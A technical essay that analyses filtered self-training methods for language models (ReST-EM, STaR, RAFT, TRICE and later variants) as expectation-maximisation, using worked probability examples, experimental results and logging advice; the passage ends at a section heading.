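According to Singh and colleagues, ReST differs from ReST-EM in that it adds human-written outputs to the model's own and runs several fine-tuning steps on the same dataset with a rising reward threshold. Adding human-written outputs means that the samples come from a mixture of human and model distributions, so the target differs from the posterior wherever people write differently from the model.

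After the first fine-tuning step, reused samples come from an outdated model, but reusing them causes no further departure from the E-step if the fine-tuning fits its target exactly. With the graded rewards used earlier (1.0, 0.6 and 0.2), a threshold of 0.5 keeps A and B, and raising it to 0.8 then leaves only A. Applying the higher threshold to the new model or to the old samples gives the same result, because the first step removed only outputs that the second would have removed anyway. In practice the fit is inexact, so the old samples only approximate the new model's posterior.

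TRICE, the procedure in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, replaces batch filtering with a Markov chain, a sequence of samples in which each depends on the one before. It stores one line of reasoning per prompt. On each visit to the prompt, the current model proposes a new one, which replaces the stored one if it leads to the correct answer and is discarded otherwise. This is a standard Metropolis sampler, which accepts a proposal with a probability that depends on the ratio of target to proposal probabilities. Here that ratio is 1 for a correct proposal and 0 for a wrong one. With the model held fixed, the stored reasoning therefore converges to the exact posterior.

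Storage also means that a hard prompt continues to contribute once the chain has found one correct line of reasoning, so prompts get equal weight instead of weight in proportion to their pass rates. However, stored samples become stale as the model changes. At a pass rate of 0.04, a stored line of reasoning lasts 25 visits on average. TRICE also uses a control variate, a quantity with a known average that the trainer subtracts from the gradient estimate to reduce noise without changing the target.

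### Why the best of K is not the posterior

Singh and colleagues describe RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) as working through small batches of prompts, drawing K outputs for each prompt and fine-tuning on the one with the highest reward. They add that RAFT with a binary reward is an instance of ReST-EM, but this is true only if the trainer also discards the selected output when it is wrong.

When K = 2, both outputs are C with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and RAFT then has to keep C. In the remaining 0.64 of cases, at least one output is correct and RAFT keeps a correct one. If it breaks ties at random, it keeps A three times as often as B, so their shares are 0.48 and 0.16. F is minus infinity for this target because the target gives C positive probability and the posterior gives it zero.

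In general, wrong outputs make up (1 − p)^K of the target, where p is the pass rate. For the three-output prompt, K = 8 brings this below 2%. But for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01, even K = 32 leaves it at about 72%, so on hard prompts the model trains mostly on its own mistakes. Discarding the selected output when it is wrong restores the exact posterior within each prompt and gives the prompt the same expected weight, 1 − (1 − p)^K, as averaging over its passing samples. Zhou and colleagues also describe rejection-sampling fine-tuning as choosing the highest-reward candidate, but the gradient they analyse has a factor that is zero for wrong answers, so their result covers only the version that discards failures.

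Unmodified RAFT performs an exact E-step if we redefine success, O = 1, to mean that an output beats K − 1 fresh samples from the current model, with ties decided at random. For K = 2, a correct output does this with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.3. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.24, 0.08 and 0.18, and rescaling gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.36, which is exactly the distribution RAFT produces. But this event gets harder as the model improves, because the fresh samples improve too. As with a rising threshold, EM's guarantee therefore doesn't carry over from one round to the next.

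### Greedy decoding and rationalisation in STaR

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts with a pretrained model and about ten worked examples. It puts these examples in front of each training question so that the model writes out its reasoning, called a rationale, before answering. It keeps the rationales that lead to the correct answer, fine-tunes the original model on them, and repeats the process with the new model.

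In STaR, the model decoded greedily, taking the most probable token at each step, so each question yields one output per round, usually a very probable one. In the three-output example that output is C, which is incorrect, so the prompt contributes nothing despite its pass rate of 0.40. If A were more probable than C, greedy decoding would always return A and never B. Hard EM, a variant of EM, replaces the posterior with its single most probable value, which here would be A. Greedy decoding finds that value only when the model's most probable output is correct. Zelikman and colleagues compare STaR to a policy gradient and say that greedy decoding reduces noise but may bias exploration.

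The worked examples in the prompt are part of the sampler. A model prompted with ten examples has a different distribution from the same model without them, so fine-tuning without the examples fits one distribution to samples from another. Keeping them during fine-tuning raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions, from 60.9% to 68.8%. The better match between sampler and model may explain the gain, but the examples could also help for other reasons.

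In the basic loop, the model stops improving once it solves no new training questions. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added rationalisation. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer as a hint and asked for a rationale. If the rationale ended in that answer, they kept it and removed the hint from the prompt before fine-tuning, as though the model had produced the rationale without help.

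When the reference answer a* is given as a hint, the model samples from a new distribution over outputs, h(y | x, a*). Both h and the posterior condition on the answer, but they differ because the posterior keeps the relative probabilities that correct outputs have without the hint, and the hint can change them. In the table's example, filtering h gives 0.22 for A and 0.78 for B. To recover the posterior, the trainer would have to weight each kept output by p_θ/h, which is 0.30/0.2 = 1.5 for A and 0.10/0.7 = 0.14 for B. Zelikman and colleagues suggest viewing rationalisation as an off-policy estimate with the hinted model as the proposal distribution. Such an estimate requires this weight, but their algorithm gives every kept rationale a weight of 1.

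Omitting the importance weight matters most for rationales that merely assert the answer. The model is likely to generate these when it sees the answer and unlikely to otherwise, so the weight would nearly eliminate them. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that rationalisation led to many more solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning, and they left it out of ReST-EM.

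Rationalisation still improved STaR's results with GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, it raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% reached by a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times larger, and it raised the share of training questions used from 69.7% to 86.7%. On addition problems, the model mostly had to master sums of one length before moving on to the next without rationalisation, but learned several lengths at once with it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. A less exact E-step can therefore work better than a more faithful one if it covers more questions.

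### What the samples miss

Coverage is the share of the target's probability that lies on outputs the trainer sampled. Even with the right sampler and weight, coverage can be zero, because a finite batch may contain no correct output. If a prompt has pass rate p, all N samples fail with probability (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.01 and N = 32 this is 0.725, so nearly three-quarters of such prompts would contribute nothing to a round. At this pass rate, a 95% chance of at least one pass requires 299 samples.

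*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection* derives the exact price of incomplete coverage for KL-penalised reinforcement learning. Let P be the Boltzmann target for a prompt and S the set of sampled outputs. Any policy Q falls short of the optimum of J_β by β · KL(Q ‖ P). If Q puts probability only on outputs in S, this divergence splits into two parts:

KL(Q ‖ P) = KL( Q ‖ P(· | S) ) + log[ 1/P(S) ].

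The best such policy is P restricted to S and rescaled, which makes the first part zero. The second part remains, so the smallest possible loss is β · log[1/P(S)].

Suppose the reward is binary, the pass rate is 0.01 and β is 0.2. The Boltzmann target gives passing outputs a total probability of 0.60. If none of the samples pass, P(S) is at most 0.40 and the loss is at least 0.18. The optimum scores only 0.18 on J_β, and the reference model scores 0.01 before training, so the loss is at least as large as the gain available from training on this prompt.

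The same algebra applies to EM, because the gap between F and the log-likelihood is KL(q ‖ q*). If q can only put probability on the set S of sampled outputs, the smallest possible gap is log[1/q*(S)]. If the samples include A but not B, q*(S) is 0.75 and the smallest gap is 0.29. If they include B but not A, q*(S) is 0.25 and the smallest gap is 1.39. If none of the samples pass, F is not finite for any q, so the trainer skips the prompt.

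More epochs of fine-tuning cannot make up for correct solutions that are missing from the data. The loss contains only the sampled outputs, so no term in it raises the probability of a missing solution, and further epochs only bring the model closer to the weighted distribution of the sampled outputs.

The formula assumes a policy that puts all its probability on the sampled outputs, but a neural network gives every output some probability, and what it learns from one prompt may help it solve another. Training can therefore raise the pass rate even on a prompt where no output in the first batch passed the filter, and sampling again from the improved model may then succeed. In the paper's experiments, which were single runs with Qwen models, refreshing the sampler in this way improved results.

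Raising the temperature is another way to look for rarer solutions. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 as an alternative to rationalisation and consistently got worse models than with the basic loop. More of the correct answers came from incorrect reasoning. In the addition task, the written working became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

### Samplers that know the answer

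If the reference answer is available, a sampler can learn to use it. Zhou and colleagues train a second model to write reasoning z from the question and an answer hint. Unlike the hinted model in STaR, this sampler learns to imitate the posterior. They generate lines of reasoning from the reasoning model without a hint, weight each by how often it leads to a correct answer, and train the second model to reproduce them given the hint.

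This training minimises forward KL from the posterior to the sampler. Maximising the ELBO over the sampler would minimise reverse KL instead, but doing so caused unexpected behaviour in pilot experiments. Zhou and colleagues warn that the sampler may collapse into shortcuts, such as copying the answer into the reasoning.

They then correct for the remaining mismatch with importance weights. The exact weight on a line of reasoning is

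ρ(z) = [ p_θ(z | x) / s(z | x, hint) ] · p_θ(correct | x, z).

The ratio in brackets is a product over every token, so it varies enormously between samples when reasoning runs to thousands of tokens. Zhou and colleagues replace it with its geometric mean per token, which they acknowledge introduces some bias. The bias can be large. If 2,000 tokens have a combined ratio of e^−100, the exact weight nearly eliminates the sample, but the geometric mean is e^−0.05, or about 0.95. With long reasoning, the correction may therefore have very little effect, leaving the induced target close to the sampler's own distribution, filtered for correctness.

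The main experiments depart further from the posterior. For each of about 17,000 questions, Zhou and colleagues generated eight responses and kept only the one with the highest weight. They trained on that response and the original solution, which a different, stronger model had written. They ran only one round, so the experiments don't test whether repeated rounds keep improving the likelihood.

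With Qwen3-4B-Base, removing the answer hint lowered the average over five maths benchmarks from 55.72 to 48.18, and the average over the science, coding and general-knowledge benchmarks from 46.12 to 37.80. Ordinary fine-tuning on the original solutions scored 51.35 in maths, which is better than the method without the hint. This is good evidence that better coverage helps, but weaker evidence for the importance weights, because the comparison changes the sampler and not the weighting rule.

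*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) applied a similar idea to a model that had stopped improving under GRPO. Korman trained an "inverse model" on the reasoning model's own correct solutions to reconstruct the reasoning from the question and the answer. With maximum likelihood alone, the inverse model tended to ignore the answer, so he added a loss that makes reasoning from correct attempts more probable than reasoning from incorrect ones. The inverse model then wrote one line of reasoning per question, which Korman kept if the original model, continuing greedily from it, reached the correct answer.

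One of the two tasks was Countdown, in which the model must combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. The original model never solved 17% of new Countdown problems, so filtering its own outputs yielded no training examples for them. The inverse model produced usable reasoning for 30% of these problems. The table gives results on hard test problems, those that the original model solved at most a quarter of the time.

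| Training on new Countdown problems | pass@1, hard | pass@32, hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Filtering the model's own outputs | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Three-quarters inverse-model reasoning, one-quarter own outputs | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| Continued GRPO | 0.23 | 0.79 |

The inverse model made many more problems solvable within 32 attempts, but continued GRPO was better when only one attempt counted. On GSM8K the benefit over filtering was small, and training only on inverse-model reasoning reduced pass@1 over all problems from 0.82 to 0.76. Korman suggests that a Countdown answer reveals much more of the solution because it is a whole expression rather than a single number. The experiments used a 0.6-billion-parameter model and two random seeds, so it is unclear how well the method would work at larger scales.

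Korman derives his method from the same likelihood as EM, but he too leaves out the importance weight. His induced target is the inverse model's distribution, restricted to reasoning that passes the check. This target equals the posterior only if the inverse model is accurate and the check removes nothing that the posterior contains. For future work, he proposes sampling several candidates per question and weighting them.

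### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A filter that checks only the final answer also accepts lucky guesses, which are false passes if the aim is to teach sound reasoning. They are more common when the answer is easier to guess. Suppose a model reasons correctly 20% of the time and otherwise picks an answer at random. With five options, lucky guesses occur in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of attempts and make up 44% of everything that passes. That share rises to 67% with two options and falls to about 4% if a random guess has a 1% chance of being right.

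An exact E-step doesn't remove lucky guesses, because they satisfy the definition of success and belong in the posterior. A sampler that finds more passing outputs may just find more of these guesses. Showing the model the answer weakens the filter further, because the model can pass by copying it. In their addition task, Zelikman and colleagues found that faulty working nearly always led to a wrong sum, but less reliably when the model had seen the correct sum.

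They also found that some of the rationales kept for CommonsenseQA restated the question's requirements and declared that the chosen option met them, without explaining why. They regard filtering out bad reasoning in tasks where guesses are often correct as an open problem. Still, the loop didn't make rationales worse overall. In a small study on questions the model answered correctly both before and after training, crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale above the earlier one.

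Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, changed ReST to avoid training on lucky guesses. They had three copies of one model cooperate on factual questions. One copy received the question and could ask the other two for help. One helper could search Wikipedia, and the other could search a database of medical abstracts. Each helper could answer from memory, search first, or mark its answer as uncertain. The group's reward was the accuracy of the final answer minus a small penalty for each search.

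Ordinary selection by reward works badly here. Suppose answering from memory succeeds one time in ten, searching succeeds seven times in ten, and each search reduces the reward by 0.01. A lucky answer from memory earns 1, while a correct answer after a search earns 0.99. If any guess is right, keeping only the best attempt therefore teaches the model to guess. Keeping every correct attempt is better, but if the model answers from memory 80% of the time, lucky guesses still make up 36% of the kept attempts.

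Eisenstein and colleagues instead group the 32 attempts at each question by their sequence of actions, such as "ask, search, answer", and average the reward within each group. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, they train on the best attempt from that group. In the example, searching averages 0.69 and guessing 0.10, so they discard the guesses. This deliberately departs from the posterior, which would keep both strategies in proportion to how often they succeed.

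After training, the helpers searched on between 10% and 48% of questions, compared with at least 97% when the same model was only prompted. Accuracy improved most where the search tool didn't suit the questions. For example, the medical-database helper's score on general-knowledge questions rose from 0.112 to 0.235. The Wikipedia helper's score fell from 0.521 to 0.434 on a set of questions about obscure entities, where searching nearly every time had worked better. The main experiments don't include unmodified ReST, so they can't separate the effect of the selection rule from that of the cooperative game.

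The rule also depends on having so few possible action sequences that several attempts share each one, whereas free-form reasoning almost never repeats word for word. The closest equivalent is to sample several answers from the same line of reasoning, as Zhou and colleagues do to estimate how often it leads to a correct one. Reasoning that ends in a guess among five options then gets a weight of about 0.2, instead of 1 when the guess is right and 0 when it is wrong. This makes the weights less noisy but leaves lucky guesses with the same total share of the target. Removing them would require a cut-off on the estimated success rate, and even that would keep reasoning that simply asserts the right answer.

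## Refitting: when fine-tuning counts as an M-step

After filtering, the trainer has a set of kept outputs and has to fit a model to them. An exact M-step finds the parameters that bring the model as close as possible to the posterior in forward KL:

minimise over θ′: Σ_x v(x) · KL( q*(· | x) ‖ p_θ′(· | x) ),

where v(x) is the weight of prompt x. In practice, fine-tuning runs for a few epochs on a finite sample, and it often starts from a different model than the one that generated the data. Whether it still counts as an M-step depends on how the new model compares with the previous one.

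### The condition for a partial refit

In generalised EM, any refit that does not lower Q counts as an M-step. In the self-training loop, the new model must therefore assign outputs drawn from the posterior an average log-probability at least as high as the old model did. The log-likelihood then rises by at least as much as Q. *Noise Benefits in Expectation-Maximization Algorithms* (2014) calls this inequality the main strength of EM.

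With a binary reward, the condition takes a simple form. The posterior is the old model restricted to passing outputs and divided by its pass rate p, so the old model's own distance from the posterior is

KL(q* ‖ p_θ) = log(1/p).

For the three-output prompt, this is log(1/0.40) = 0.92. A new model with pass rate p′ has the distance

KL(q* ‖ p_θ′) = log(1/p′) + KL( q* ‖ p_θ′(· | pass) ),

where the last term measures how far the new model has changed the proportions among correct outputs. That term is never negative. So if fine-tuning brings the total below 0.92, the new pass rate must be above 0.40.

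Suppose fine-tuning moves A, B and C from 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60 to 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40. The distance falls to 0.51 and the pass rate rises to 0.60. The refit closes less than half the gap, but it is a valid generalised EM step. A refit can also raise the pass rate without meeting the condition. Probabilities of 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40 give the same pass rate of 0.60, but the distance is 1.83, twice the old model's, because this model rarely produces A.

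An inexact E-step makes the condition harder to meet. Sampling at temperature 0.5 gave an induced target of 0.90 for A and 0.10 for B. The old model's distance from that target is 0.99, and a refit is certain to raise the pass rate only if it reduces the distance to below 0.92, an improvement of more than 0.07.

### Fitting samples instead of the posterior

Fine-tuning raises Q̂, an estimate of Q averaged over the kept samples. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo EM. Q and the likelihood can fall even as Q̂ rises.

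In a simulated example from *Network Inference from Co-Occurrences*, Q̂ rose steadily with 10 samples per observation, but the likelihood did not. With 1,000 samples per observation, the algorithm behaved almost like exact EM. *On Convergence Properties of the Monte Carlo EM Algorithm* (2012) recounts Chan and Ledolter's 1995 proof that, from a suitable start and with enough samples, Monte Carlo EM gets arbitrarily close to a maximiser of the likelihood with high probability. Neither result establishes how many samples a language model needs.

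In filtered self-training, the training pass rate may not show the damage from too few samples. Every kept output passes, so a model that has fully memorised the kept outputs for a prompt will always pass on that prompt. If the batch contains only A, fine-tuning to completion gives A a probability of 1. The pass rate is then perfect, but the distance from the posterior is infinite because the model gives B, which the posterior includes, a probability of 0. The model loses correct solutions that the batch missed, and it does worse on new prompts, where memorised text is of little use.

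Hard prompts have the noisiest estimates because they yield the fewest passing samples. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) therefore varies the number of samples per prompt according to its pass rate and the size of its gradient. In a simplified version where all prompts have equally large gradients and equal weight, a prompt with n samples and pass rate p contributes variance proportional to 1/(n·p). For a fixed total number of samples, the total variance is lowest when n is proportional to 1/√p. With 200 samples and pass rates of 0.40 and 0.04, the easier prompt gets 48 samples and the harder one 152. On average, 19 and 6 of these pass, compared with 40 and 4 under an equal split. In experiments with Qwen models, the full method converged two to four times faster than RAFT with uniform sampling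 and reached higher accuracy.

### Epochs, stopping rules and shared parameters

Fine-tuning for only a few epochs can still count as an M-step if it starts from the previous model. At the old parameters, Q and the log-likelihood have the same gradient, so a small enough step along it raises both. Stopping early makes the gain smaller. Yao and colleagues build their method on such gradient steps and point out that an earlier convergence analysis of EM for reasoning assumed that the E-step and M-step were both solved exactly in every round.

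Errors from incomplete refits add up. For the exponentially weighted version of the loop, *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* bounds the total reward lost over several rounds by a sum that includes one error term per refit. The paper also uses Pinsker's inequality, which converts a KL divergence into a limit on differences in probability. If a refit comes within 0.02 of its target in forward KL, the probability of any set of outputs is within 0.1 of its target value. A prompt whose pass rate should be 0.80 will then have a pass rate of at least 0.70, but the bound doesn't rule out a pass rate of zero for a prompt that should have 0.08.

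Singh and colleagues fine-tune until reward on a separate set of validation prompts stops improving, which is a different criterion from EM's. EM's guarantee concerns the training prompts, and further training might bring the model closer to the posterior on those prompts while making it worse on new ones. Early stopping leaves the M-step incomplete to avoid this, which is usually a sensible trade.

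The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so even an exact M-step can lower the pass rate on some prompts, as long as gains on others outweigh the loss.

Low-rank updates restrict the model further. LoRA, the usual method, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, called an adapter. The guarantee still holds if training can reach the previous model, because the best fit among the reachable models is then at least as good as the previous one. Continuing to train the same adapter satisfies this condition. So does merging it into the weights and adding a new one, or training a new adapter of the same rank and placement on the original weights.

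The way a trainer averages the loss can unintentionally change the target. Some implementations divide each output's loss by its number of tokens, which weights each output by 1/length. If A has 100 tokens and B has 300, the target ratio of A to B changes from 3:1 to 9:1. Dividing the whole batch's loss by a single constant doesn't change the target.

### Restarting from the base model

ReST-EM and STaR fine-tune the original model again in each round, whereas ReST continues from the latest model. An exact M-step would reach the same minimum loss from either start. The starting point matters for a partial refit, because the result must improve on the previous round's model to count as a generalised EM step, and a refit from the original model starts with a much higher loss than that model.

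Suppose the first round moves the base model two-thirds of the way to the posterior. A, B and C then have probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and the pass rate is 0.80. The second posterior is the same as the first because A is still three times as probable as B. The table compares ways to do the second refit.

| Second refit | Pass rate | Distance from posterior |
|---|---|---|
| None (model after round one) | 0.80 | 0.22 |
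| Continue, two-thirds of the way | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Restart, two-thirds of the way | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Restart, halfway | 0.70 | 0.36 |

In the last row, fine-tuning lowers the likelihood and produces a worse model than the one that generated its data. The training curve still appears to show improvement, because the distance falls from 0.92 to 0.36 during fine-tuning.

The third row shows that a restarted round with the same amount of fine-tuning makes progress only if its data are better. In practice they often are, because an improved sampler solves more prompts. If the first round raises a prompt's pass rate from 0.01 to 0.03, perhaps by training on other prompts, the chance of at least one pass in 32 samples rises from 28% to 62%.

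Restarting each round from the base model reduces drift, because the final model is only one fine-tuning run away from the base, however many rounds the trainer runs. Continued training accumulates changes, including any that harm other abilities. An explicit penalty can also limit drift while keeping a guarantee. If the M-step maximises Q minus λ·D(θ′), where D is a fixed measure of distance from the base model, then the log-likelihood minus λ·D cannot fall. Restarting and stopping early also keeps the model close to the base, but provides no such guarantee.

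Singh and colleagues compared the two options on programming problems with PaLM 2-S*, a version of Google's PaLM 2 for code. The two gave similar results on APPS, which supplied the training problems, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems.

### The ReST-EM experiments

The main 2023 experiments by Singh and colleagues remain the most detailed test of the loop under the name EM. In each round, the model generated 32 solutions per problem for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 64 for APPS. It sampled at a temperature of 0.7 from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Singh and colleagues kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem and fine-tuned the base model on them, with the same worked examples in the prompt as during sampling.

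| Training problems | Smaller model | Gain, points | Larger model | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | PaLM 2-S | 5.94 | PaLM 2-L | 6.34 |
| APPS | PaLM 2-S* | 5.6 | PaLM 2-L | 6.4 |

These gains are in accuracy on test problems, and accuracy on the training problems also rose, roughly linearly from round to round. Under EM, training accuracy should not fall if the refits are good enough. Since restarting removes the guarantee, the steady rise is evidence that they were good enough.

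Test accuracy on MATH improved mostly in the first round, with small gains afterwards. On APPS, test accuracy fell in the second round while training accuracy kept rising, and performance on HumanEval fell too. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS had less than a third as many training problems as MATH. EM doesn't predict this decline or rule it out, because its likelihood covers only the training prompts.

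Singh and colleagues also tested whether several rounds are necessary. On MATH, PaLM 2-L reached 40.3% accuracy after one round with three times as many solutions per problem, compared with 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. A perfectly flexible model with an exact M-step would need only one round for every prompt with a passing sample, so the benefit of further rounds suggests that the refits were partial or that some prompts had no passing sample. The differences are small, though, and the runs weren't repeated. In another experiment, training on 4,000 questions gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000, which they say may be due to variance in fine-tuning.

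The trained PaLM 2-L had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k tested, usually with the largest gap at k = 1. For a single prompt, a higher pass rate raises pass@k at every k. If the pass rate rises from 0.40 to 0.60, pass@1 gains 0.20 but pass@4 gains only about 0.10, because both models usually succeed within four attempts. EM doesn't guarantee an improvement in the average over prompts, since some prompts can get worse, and it guarantees even less for test problems. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer among 64 samples, rose from 44.02% to 48.82% on MATH after training, a gain of 4.8 points that is somewhat smaller than the gain in single-answer accuracy.

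Several other findings lie outside what EM can explain by itself:

- Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions beat fine-tuning on human ones, even with one solution of each kind for the same 5,000 or so MATH questions. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model's solutions are closer to what it already writes. The formula above supports this, since the posterior is only log(1/p) away from the model that generated it, or 4.6 even at a pass rate of 0.01.
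- PaLM 2-S learned more from PaLM 2-L's solutions than from its own. The larger model had solved more of the questions, and this apparently outweighed the mismatch between the two models.
- Problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time improved most. EM guarantees a total and doesn't specify which prompts contribute to it.
- Training on MATH or APPS caused no major loss on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 varied reasoning tasks. The MATH-trained model also did well on a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics, behind only GPT-4 among the models compared.

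The last result may depend on restarting and on the small number of rounds. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) found that repeated fine-tuning on grade-school problems could significantly harm performance on algebra problems from MATH.

### Later experiments on open models

Salemi, Li and colleagues (2025) report the closest repetition on an open model in *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation*. They ran ReST-EM on Gemma 2B with nearly the same settings: 32 outputs per prompt, temperature 0.7, at most 10 kept, and three rounds with a restart each time. The model wrote emails, abstracts, reviews and posts in a particular user's style. The larger Gemma 7B scored each output from 0 to 1 for similarity to what the user had written, and the filter kept only those that scored 1.

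ReST-EM achieved an average test score of 0.427, compared with 0.398 for ordinary fine-tuning. A version in which the model first wrote out its reasoning about the user's preferences reached 0.455. On average, both kept improving with more rounds, so the loop does not always lead to the regression seen on APPS. However, Gemma 7B also assigned the test scores, so part of the gain may be specific to how that model scores.

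Salemi and colleagues also varied the number of outputs per prompt from 8 to 128 in a single round, and average performance rose and then fell. Monte Carlo EM gives no reason to expect a fall, since more samples should bring Q̂ closer to Q. The researchers suggest that the greater diversity among high-scoring outputs may have made the data harder to learn from. If so, the problem lies in the refit, because a small model may have difficulty fitting a broad target that it could approximate more easily from fewer examples.

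In a further comparison, they started from a model they had already fine-tuned on generated reasoning and reached only 96% of the score they got from the base model. They conclude that restarting from the base model each round is better. But the comparison covers one round, and the fine-tuned model had learned from another model's reasoning, so it doesn't test whether to continue from a model that the loop produced.

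The Qwen experiments in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection* continue training from the latest model. One baseline weights each output by its raw reward, which is the same as filtering when rewards are 0 or 1. With rank-8 LoRA adapters, one round of this baseline raised Qwen3-8B from 87.72% to 89.23% on GSM8K and from 55.80% to 58.36% on MATH. Exponential weights on outputs from the same sampler reached 90.67% and 61.96%. Low-rank refits can thus produce gains comparable to those of 2023, although these results come from single runs.

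With exponential weights, accuracy often peaked and then levelled off or fell as fine-tuning on the first dataset continued. Drawing new samples from the improved model raised the best accuracy by 1.0 to 1.7 points in four settings, although the runs with new samples weren't matched for budget. In one setting, Qwen3.5-9B trained on about 87,000 coding problems, and its HumanEval accuracy rose from 92.39% to 94.13%. Unlike the APPS runs, this run didn't get worse after new sampling, which is consistent with the suspicion that APPS was too small. But the gain amounts to only about three of HumanEval's 164 problems.

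A clearer case of a harmful second round appears in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (2025), where a model trains on material from debates between models, so the method is only an analogue of filtered self-training. With sampling at temperature 1.0, Qwen-1.5B lost 2.0 points on GSM8K in the second round, and its gain on GSM-Plus, a harder variant, fell from 33.5 points in the first round to 13.5. Lower temperatures reduced this forgetting, and the KL divergence between successive models fell with it, from 0.37 at temperature 1.0 to 0.19 at 0.4 and 0.11 at 0. Models above 3 billion parameters did not need a lower temperature.

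Developers of larger systems have adopted parts of the recipe. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), four rounds of adding filtered outputs to the fine-tuning data brought consistent improvements. Each round also collected new, challenging prompts, which should reduce overfitting. However, reinforcement learning ran between rounds, so the gains can't be attributed to refitting alone. *Do not be greedy, Think Twice* (2026) describes a loop for extracting information from documents that stops when the best selection score no longer improves, then trains a freshly initialised model on the best outputs from the preceding round. None of these experiments compares restarting with continuing over several rounds on the same open model, so the 2023 comparison on PaLM 2-S* is still the most direct evidence.

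### What to log

Training loss can't reveal a failed M-step, since it also falls when the model memorises its samples or when a restarted refit stops too soon. A trainer can test the generalised EM condition directly by setting aside some kept outputs for the training prompts before fine-tuning. Afterwards, both models score these outputs, and the trainer averages

log p_θ′(y | x) − log p_θ(y | x).

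This average estimates the gain in Q. If the kept outputs follow the posterior, a true gain of 0.10 means the pass rate has risen by at least a factor of e^0.10, or about 10%. The old model must be the one that generated the data, even if fine-tuning restarted from the base model. The log-probabilities must also cover whole outputs, which makes them noisy. If the differences between the models' log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 2, 400 outputs give a standard error of 0.10, which is too large to detect a gain of 0.10, while 10,000 outputs give a standard error of 0.02.

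The pass rate on training prompts is a second check. *A review of Monte Carlo-based versions of the EM algorithm* (2024) notes that EM raises the likelihood without ever evaluating it, which is useful when the likelihood is hard to compute. In self-training, the next round of sampling estimates the likelihood anyway. Recording each prompt's pass rate and the share of prompts with at least one pass takes almost no extra work, using the same sampling settings every time. The other quantities to record are pass rates on validation prompts and the KL divergence between successive models.

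| Gain on held-out kept outputs | Pass rate, training prompts | Pass rate, validation prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Rises | Rises | The refit worked |
| Positive | Rises | Falls | Overfitting to the training prompts |
| Negative, though training loss fell | Rises | Flat or falls | Memorising particular outputs |
| Negative, but better than the base model | Falls | Falls | A restarted refit stopped too soon |
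| Positive | Falls | Falls | Noise, or kept outputs that don't follow the posterior |

If a restarted refit stops too soon, the trainer can fine-tune for longer or start from the previous model instead. The trainer can also keep the previous model until a refit beats it on fresh samples, so that a bad refit doesn't generate the next round's data.

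## Repeating the loop: what it converges to

Each round of filtered self-training starts from the model that the previous round produced. If sampling and refitting were exact, the starting model and the reward alone would determine what the rounds converge to, and the result would differ between binary and graded rewards. Real runs also change the model in ways unrelated to the reward, and comparing them with the exact result helps to separate those changes from the ones the reward causes.

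### What exact rounds produce

An exact round multiplies the probability of each output by f(r) and rescales the results to sum to one. If f stays the same, the next round multiplies by f(r) again, so after t rounds

p_t(y | x) ∝ p_0(y | x) · f(r(x, y))^t,

where p_0 is the starting model. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SIFR*, derive this formula for image generators with f(r) = r. If one output earns more than another, its relative probability grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

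With a binary reward, f(r)^t equals f(r), because raising 1 or 0 to a power doesn't change it. The first round changes the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and a second round leaves them unchanged.

Now let the rewards be 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, with f(r) = r. The first round gives probabilities of 0.857, 0.143 and 0, and the second gives 0.923, 0.077 and 0. C disappears because its reward is zero, while B's probability relative to A's halves in every round. If B's reward were 0.95, each halving would take about 14 rounds, but A would still end up with all the probability. With graded rewards, second-best outputs survive only because training stops. To avoid this, a trainer can convert the reward to pass or fail with a fixed threshold.

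EM can stop at a local maximum, as it did with the three clumps and two bell curves. That can't happen here if the model can represent any distribution over outputs, because the likelihood is then the log of a weighted sum of the probabilities and has no separate peaks. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result for decisions made in several steps, such as writing one token after another. With finitely many states and actions, the shortfall from the optimum eventually shrinks at least geometrically. According to *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026), the proof requires strictly positive rewards and a starting policy that gives every action some probability. A binary reward violates the first condition, but the formula for p_t covers that case directly.

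The condition on the starting policy matters more in practice, because an output with zero probability under p_0 has zero probability in every later round, whatever its reward. The theorem also excludes function approximation, so it doesn't cover neural networks, whose shared parameters can prevent an exact fit.

### The Boltzmann target keeps its prior

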